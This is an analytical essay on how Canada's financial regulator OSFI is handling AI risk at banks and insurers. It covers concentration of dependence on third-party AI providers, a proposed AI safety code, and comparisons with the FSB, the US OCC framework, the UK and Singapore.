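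If the clause only requires suppliers to say whether they use AI, most may soon answer yes, and the insurer will learn very little. It would learn more by asking which tasks use AI, which company's model they use, whether customers' data goes to that company and what happens when the model is unavailable. It could also ask for 30 days' notice before any of this changes.

The FSB reports that some internationally active banks handle the problem by requesting standard disclosures from vendors, putting notification clauses in contracts, and reading vendors' release notes to spot new, unapproved AI features. A small insurer can read release notes without any bargaining power, although this won't help with a supplier that doesn't publish them. Small institutions could also share the cost of an audit, since B-10 allows pooled audits.

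If a supplier still won't provide enough information, the FSB recommends extra testing before launch, closer human oversight, and starting with low-risk uses. It calls these controls "sub-optimal". If they don't reduce the risk enough, the institution may decide not to use the product.

### What one institution cannot fix

Suppose every insurer follows OSFI's advice, and most of those that use Provider A choose Provider B as their backup. Of every 100 requests that insurers send, Provider A handles 60 and Provider B handles 25, with room for only five more. If Provider A fails, Provider B can take only five of the 60 displaced requests, or about 8%. An insurer that tested the switch on an ordinary day would have passed, because no other insurer was switching at the same time.

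An insurer could not discover a shortage of capacity by mapping only its own suppliers. During the B-10 consultation, institutions told OSFI that they would find it difficult to assess concentration risk individually. OSFI still expects them to assess it, but for systemic risk it asks them to do so only "to the greatest extent possible". The FSB suggests joint scenario tests and sector-wide exercises that include the AI providers, which could reveal a shortage if enough institutions took part.

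A supervisor is better placed to see shared dependencies across institutions. Institutions must give OSFI information about their suppliers on request, so OSFI could collect their dependency maps and count how many lead to the same provider. The workshop participants proposed that supervisors use AI to track such dependencies and incidents in real time. OSFI would still miss firms it doesn't supervise. Mondaq's *Basel Committee reaffirms OSFI's guidelines for the sound management of third-party risk* notes that international principles call on supervisors to monitor critical suppliers together across sectors and borders, which B-10 does not require. OSFI's Supervisory Framework does provide for communication with provincial regulators and some foreign ones.

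International authorities have warned of this risk since at least 2024, though they have had little data. The FSB (2024) listed dependence on outside suppliers among the ways AI could increase risk to the financial system. The FSB (2025) reported that generative AI relied on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. It proposed indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable these suppliers are, but said authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. Muncaster reported that Andrew Bailey, in his August 2026 letter, connected frontier AI with "highly concentrated third-party service providers" and warned of damage to confidence across the market.

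The FSB's newest advice is for financial institutions. The FSB (2026) said when it proposed the 12 practices in June that it did not intend to set an international standard. The final version is also voluntary, according to DIGIT, and includes additions on third-party risk. An institution can use it to improve its own contracts and backup plans, but not to make a model provider build more capacity.

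OSFI's workshop on AI and financial stability, held on 29 October 2025 with the finance department, the Bank of Canada and the Global Risk Institute, went further. More than 50 people from industry, government and universities attended. They noted that most AI and cloud suppliers operate outside financial regulation, which makes it hard to judge how likely a failure is or how far it would spread. When the organisers asked what would do most to strengthen resilience against third-party risk, participants could choose up to two answers:

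| Action | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Legislation on AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| Stronger disclosure requirements | 33% |
| Moving AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

The vote shows what one invited group thought, and the published results don't separate regulators from the firms they supervise. Even so, the two most popular answers both depend on action beyond a single institution. Participants pointed to the UK's 2024 regime for critical third parties, which sets service and resilience standards for suppliers. OSFI's July measures apply only to the institutions that buy from them.

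## Whether discretionary practices are enough

On 7 October 2026, Superintendent Peter Routledge told the Global Risk Institute's summit in Toronto that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. According to Chouiekh, Routledge said OSFI had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards for how banks use AI. The July bulletin leaves all 33 measures to each institution's discretion, but a code could make some of them mandatory.

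### The proposed safety code

Routledge said rapid advances in AI prompted the change. He cited frontier models such as Mythos, which criminals could use for cyber attacks, and agents that operate with little human oversight. "That's frightening," he told reporters. Chouiekh said the code would go beyond OSFI's earlier bulletins and set a "minimum level of safety or resilience" across the system.

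The code had not been drafted at that point and had no approved timeline, though Routledge said consultation could come as early as spring. The code's legal form is also unclear. If OSFI issued it as a guideline, supervisors would rate institutions against it, as they do with B-13.

Institutions would probably get time to prepare, since OSFI gave them about 12 months for B-10, 18 for B-13 and 20 for E-23. If OSFI consulted from April to October 2027, published the code immediately afterward and allowed a similar period, the code would take effect between October 2028 and June 2029. A regulatory notice would be faster.

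The day after Routledge spoke, OSFI published its 2026 Semi-Annual Risk Outlook, an update to its April annual outlook. OSFI (2026) announced it as a "fall risk update focused on frontier AI". According to The Canadian Press, it describes how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks. OSFI's April news release had not included AI among the three key risks, but six months later AI was the main subject. Routledge's comment on the October outlook was more upbeat than his remarks the day before. He called resilience a competitive advantage and said institutions that use AI responsibly would be in a position to thrive.

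OSFI's *Media advisory* (2026) announced that Routledge would speak about AI in Canadian finance again on 27 October. No draft of the code appears to have followed by early December. On 4 December, Chouiekh (2026) reported in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks* that cyber security and AI had dominated the six largest banks' latest earnings calls.

### The case for minimum standards

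The argument for a code depends on three claims: that institutions differ in how ready they are, that weakness at one can harm others, and that voluntary practices will not improve the weakest institutions. If any of these is wrong, the case for compulsory practices is much weaker.

The claim about readiness is well supported. Routledge said Canadian banks are generally prepared for AI risks but some are further ahead than others, and OSFI's workshops found that most of the expertise is in large institutions. But a small trust company that uses AI only to summarise meetings doesn't need many controls. The danger comes from institutions whose controls are inadequate for the way they use AI, and there are no public figures on how many of those exist.

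Whether a weakness at one bank affects other institutions depends on the kind of weakness. If a bank's refund agent pays customers too much, that bank bears the loss. Other institutions are affected if an intruder uses the agent to send fraudulent payments to accounts at other banks, or if the bank can't make its own payments for a day. Loss of confidence can also spread. *Adopting AI in Financial Services*, the law firm Fasken's summary of the workshops, lists false claims about institutions' solvency among the threats. Customers may be more inclined to believe such a claim about their own bank if another bank has just stopped making payments.

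When weakness does spread, the least prepared institutions matter most. Suppose 30 institutions are connected to the same payment system. Each year, 25 of them have a 0.5% chance of a breach that spreads, and the other five have a 6% chance. If the breaches are independent, these invented figures give the following results:

| Change | Chance of at least one such breach in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
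| The 25 stronger institutions halve their risk | 31% |
| The five weaker ones cut their risk from 6% to 2% | 20% |

The stronger institutions could spend a great deal and barely change the outcome. However, the calculation gives every breach equal weight, although a breach at a small trust company would probably do less damage than one at a national bank.

The claim that voluntary practices won't be enough is partly about incentives. Suppose a control costs a weaker institution $300,000 a year and cuts its annual risk of a breach from 6% to 2%. If a breach would cost the institution $2 million, the control saves it an average of $80,000 a year, so it has a good financial reason not to buy the control. If the breach would also cost other institutions $10 million, the total saving averages $480,000 a year and the control is worth buying. A minimum standard would make the institution buy it.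 But if the breach would cost others only $3 million, the total saving would be $200,000 a year, and the same standard would waste money.

There is little direct evidence on this claim. OSFI has not published how many institutions adopted the July measures, and institutions had less than three months to adopt them before Routledge spoke. The measures also aren't entirely voluntary in practice, because supervisors can already give an institution with weak controls a worse rating.

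A standard also can't supply the expertise that weak institutions lack. A small insurer could buy a monitoring product to comply with the code and have nobody who understands its alerts. Fasken notes that the shortage of AI skills leaves both smaller firms and oversight bodies more exposed, and Routledge said OSFI needs more specialists at a time when federal agencies are under pressure to limit their headcount. Without them, supervisors might check that an institution has an AI policy but be unable to tell whether its controls work.

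### The case for discretion

OSFI's existing guidelines apply to AI because they apply to technology of any kind. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that US examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He holds this view even though recent federal guidance did not set rules.

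This is a good argument against a code that only repeats B-13, but it is weaker where the guidelines give little detail, such as on how a loan officer should use an AI system's answer. Institutions also have to work out how general wording applies to an agent, and they may reach different conclusions. Fasken reports that limited AI-specific guidance had contributed to uncertainty about existing requirements. OSFI could reduce that uncertainty by explaining its guidelines in more detail, without adding new minimums.

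Another argument for discretion is that detailed rules go out of date. In 2026 the main American bank regulators overhauled their guidance on model risk and, as Orrick (2026) notes, explicitly left out generative and agentic AI. By November, one of them had published a separate framework covering both. Canada's code would face the same problem over a longer period. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute measured in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete grows about sixfold a year.

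But some rules stay useful longer than others. A requirement that credentials expire after 15 minutes might look lax or pointless in two years, while a requirement that the institution can stop any agent before it does serious damage would still make sense, even if the agent were much faster. The objection is therefore a reason to define minimum requirements by their results and let institutions choose the method. B-10 already sets minimum expectations for critical suppliers without listing particular products or technologies.

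Caution also carries risks. RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025) quotes an American regulator's warning that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance". Global Risk Institute's *AI Risks and Opportunities* suggests that failing to use AI's benefits may be as consequential as mismanaging its threats. Neither quantifies the risk. It is clearest in cyber defence, where a bank that delays a useful detection tool for six months of paperwork stays exposed in the meantime.

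Routledge himself has made a broader version of this argument. On 2 November he said OSFI might have gone too far in protecting the financial sector against shocks. *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure* (McIntyre, 2026) reports his view that if regulation focused entirely on stability, "the industry itself will stop innovating". He said OSFI was raising its tolerance for risk and the system was "tough enough to take a punch". In June OSFI had lowered a capital cushion for the largest banks from 3.5% to 3% of their risk-weighted assets, to give them more room to lend and invest.

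Routledge's two positions conflict less than they seem to. OSFI can accept that a badly run bank will occasionally fail and still want to stop its faults from spreading to others. The November remarks, as McIntyre reports them, were mostly about capital, growth and competition, but they suggest that a long code covering every use of AI would fit poorly with OSFI's wider policy.

Small lenders are the difficult case because a minimum standard is most likely to improve them but would also burden them most. Routledge had said in September that OSFI would look at easing their capital requirements and making it simpler for new firms to enter the market. But a control that costs $300,000 a year would take 10% of the profit of a trust company that earns $3 million, and almost none of a national bank's. OSFI could limit the burden by tying each minimum to what an AI system can do, so that a trust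 company whose agents can't move money would not need the controls for agents that can.

### What the AGILE framework could contribute

Routledge said the code would probably build on the Financial Industry Forum on AI, which OSFI runs with the Global Risk Institute, and on OSFI's work with the FSB. The forum's second phase consisted of four workshops in 2025. Lexpert's *Forum on AI in financial sector explores importance of awareness, guardrails, innovation* puts the number of participants at over 170, including regulators, banks, insurers, consumer groups and universities. The final report, published on 23 March 2026, arranges their proposals under the name AGILE, for awareness, guardrails, innovation, learning and ecosystem resiliency. Fasken sets out the priorities for each:

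| Part | Immediate priorities | Short- and medium-term priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Boards and executives understand AI risks and prepare for agents | Stress tests that include economic shocks caused by AI |
| Guardrails | Basic controls that work, including cyber hygiene and checks on suppliers | Governance that adapts, strong data standards, explainable decisions for customers |
| Innovation | More experiments and wider use, with safeguards | Investment in staff and tools; modernised computer systems |
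| Learning | AI training across the industry | University partnerships; AI literacy for consumers |
| Ecosystem resiliency | Regulators start to clarify how existing rules apply to AI | A legal framework and common formats for sharing information about threats |

OSFI would have to do a lot of work to turn the report's proposals into minimum standards. A supervisor can't test whether a bank has an "AI growth mindset", which the report recommends under innovation. Several of the other proposals are for regulators or the whole industry, so no single institution could comply with them.

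The guardrails come closest to a code, since their slogan is to "make best practice regular practice", but OSFI would still need to define what satisfies them. For example, "human oversight for high-impact decisions" could mean that someone approves each loan refusal, or that someone looks at a monthly report. The FSB's recommendations are more precise in places, such as on approval for large transactions.

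Parts of the report, which isn't OSFI guidance, also support the case for discretion. Participants asked regulators to begin with clarification, and their priorities for innovation include outcomes-based supervision. An institution that opposed a detailed code could quote the framework to support its position.

### The American framework

The OCC, the American supervisor of national banks, published its AI framework on 4 November, four weeks after Routledge's announcement. The title of the bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading for most readers, because researchers usually use the term for AI that far surpasses people. The OCC uses it for everything that American law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because the 2026 guidance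 on model risk covers other models. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

OSFI wrote its bulletin for institutions, whereas the OCC wrote its framework for bank examiners. The OCC's framework has even less formal force than recommended practices. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners adapt their work to the bank's size and the importance of each use of the technology. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

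Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows them what an examiner may ask. OSFI has published nothing comparable on AI for its own supervisors, so Canadian institutions have to guess which of the 33 measures supervisors will ask about.

The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Some components belong to more than one:

- **Purpose** covers what a system may do.
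- **Risk** covers what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- **Control** covers human approval and monitoring, model risk, data, privacy, legal compliance and cyber security.
- **Oversight** covers governance, performance monitoring and reporting.
- **Resilience** covers recovery from failures, including cyber incidents.
- **Assurance** covers testing, documentation, suppliers and internal audit.

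The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The factors that Morrison Foerster lists for classifying a use include the consequences and reversibility of a decision, the sensitivity of the data, the system's permissions and what else depends on the system. On these factors, an agent that refunds $240 would rank above a tool that summarises meetings. An agent that can email customers' records outside the bank might rank higher still, because a leak can't be undone.

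OSFI leaves several of these subjects open in the July bulletin:

| Subject | OSFI's July bulletin | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Uses "high-risk", "high-impact" and "material" without defining them | Factors for classifying each use, and illustrative tiers |
| Documentation | Auditable records of how AI informs important decisions | Also a record of what the system is and isn't for, who may use it, what it may access and when a person must step in |
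| Testing | Normal conditions, stressed conditions and edge cases | The range, frequency and independence of tests depend on the importance of the use |
| Independent challenge | Not mentioned | A component on internal audit and independent challenge |
| Privacy | No sensitive data in public or unapproved tools; controls against leaks | Also retention, deletion, consent and transfers across borders |
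| Agents from outside | Not mentioned | Recovery plans may cover outside agents that use the bank's channels |

The comparison is a little unfair to OSFI, because the risk ratings and independent review in E-23 will fill some of these gaps from May 2027. The omission in the last row is more serious. Canadian banks were already blocking outside AI agents by November, so they need to decide which ones to let in, and the bulletin contains no advice on this.

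OSFI is more specific about access than the OCC, and its list of short-lived credentials, allow-lists and API gateways would be more useful to an engineer. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework gives only the more general advice to manage identities and access and to treat an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit. An auditor would find that advice more useful than OSFI's list.

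The American framework partly supports the case for discretion, because the OCC looked at the same technology and chose not to set minimums. But it also weakens the argument that guidance must be vague to stay current. The OCC explained in detail how to classify and document AI systems, and it avoided the problem of outdated rules by making the document non-binding and promising to revise it.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

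The UK's regime for critical third parties goes further than both documents because it applies to suppliers themselves. Global Risk Institute's *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience*, a follow-up to the AGILE report, points to the UK and the European Union as models for designating critical AI providers as essential financial infrastructure. A Canadian safety code for institutions would not apply to suppliers, so it would not solve the problem of many insurers relying on the same backup provider.

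The same follow-up cites Singapore and Hong Kong as examples of treating AI literacy as a basic skill for everyone, which is broader than OSFI's advice on educating senior managers. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a paper on the cyber risks of generative AI in July 2024, two years before OSFI's bulletin, which includes the paper in its reading list.

### Which measures could become minimums

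The case for a code is strong for some of the July measures and weak for others. It is strongest where a failure could harm other institutions and a supervisor can check the control without relying on the institution's description.

If an institution has an AI agent that can send payments to other banks, for example, OSFI could require the institution to give the agent its own identity, cap its payments, and show that someone can suspend it at any hour. A supervisor could ask for a demonstration. The requirement would still make sense with newer models, and it wouldn't apply to institutions without such an agent.

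Senior managers' knowledge of AI matters a great deal, but it would make a poor minimum requirement because banks would probably meet it with a yearly online course and a certificate. OSFI would learn more by asking a manager to explain what the bank's agent did the last time it failed. The case for requiring banks to map their suppliers is stronger, but still mixed. OSFI would benefit from receiving the maps in a standard format, but it already has the power to ask for them.

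OSFI could ask institutions to adopt each of the remaining measures or record why they chose something else. This would cost a small institution much less than a full set of compulsory controls. OSFI would also learn which measures institutions reject and whether their reasons are good.

OSFI could start on this before the consultation by asking every institution which of the 33 measures it has adopted and what its AI systems can do. If the institutions with the most powerful agents already have strong controls, the case for a code is much weaker. If several have agents that can move money and nobody on duty who can stop them, OSFI would have good reason not to wait until 2028.
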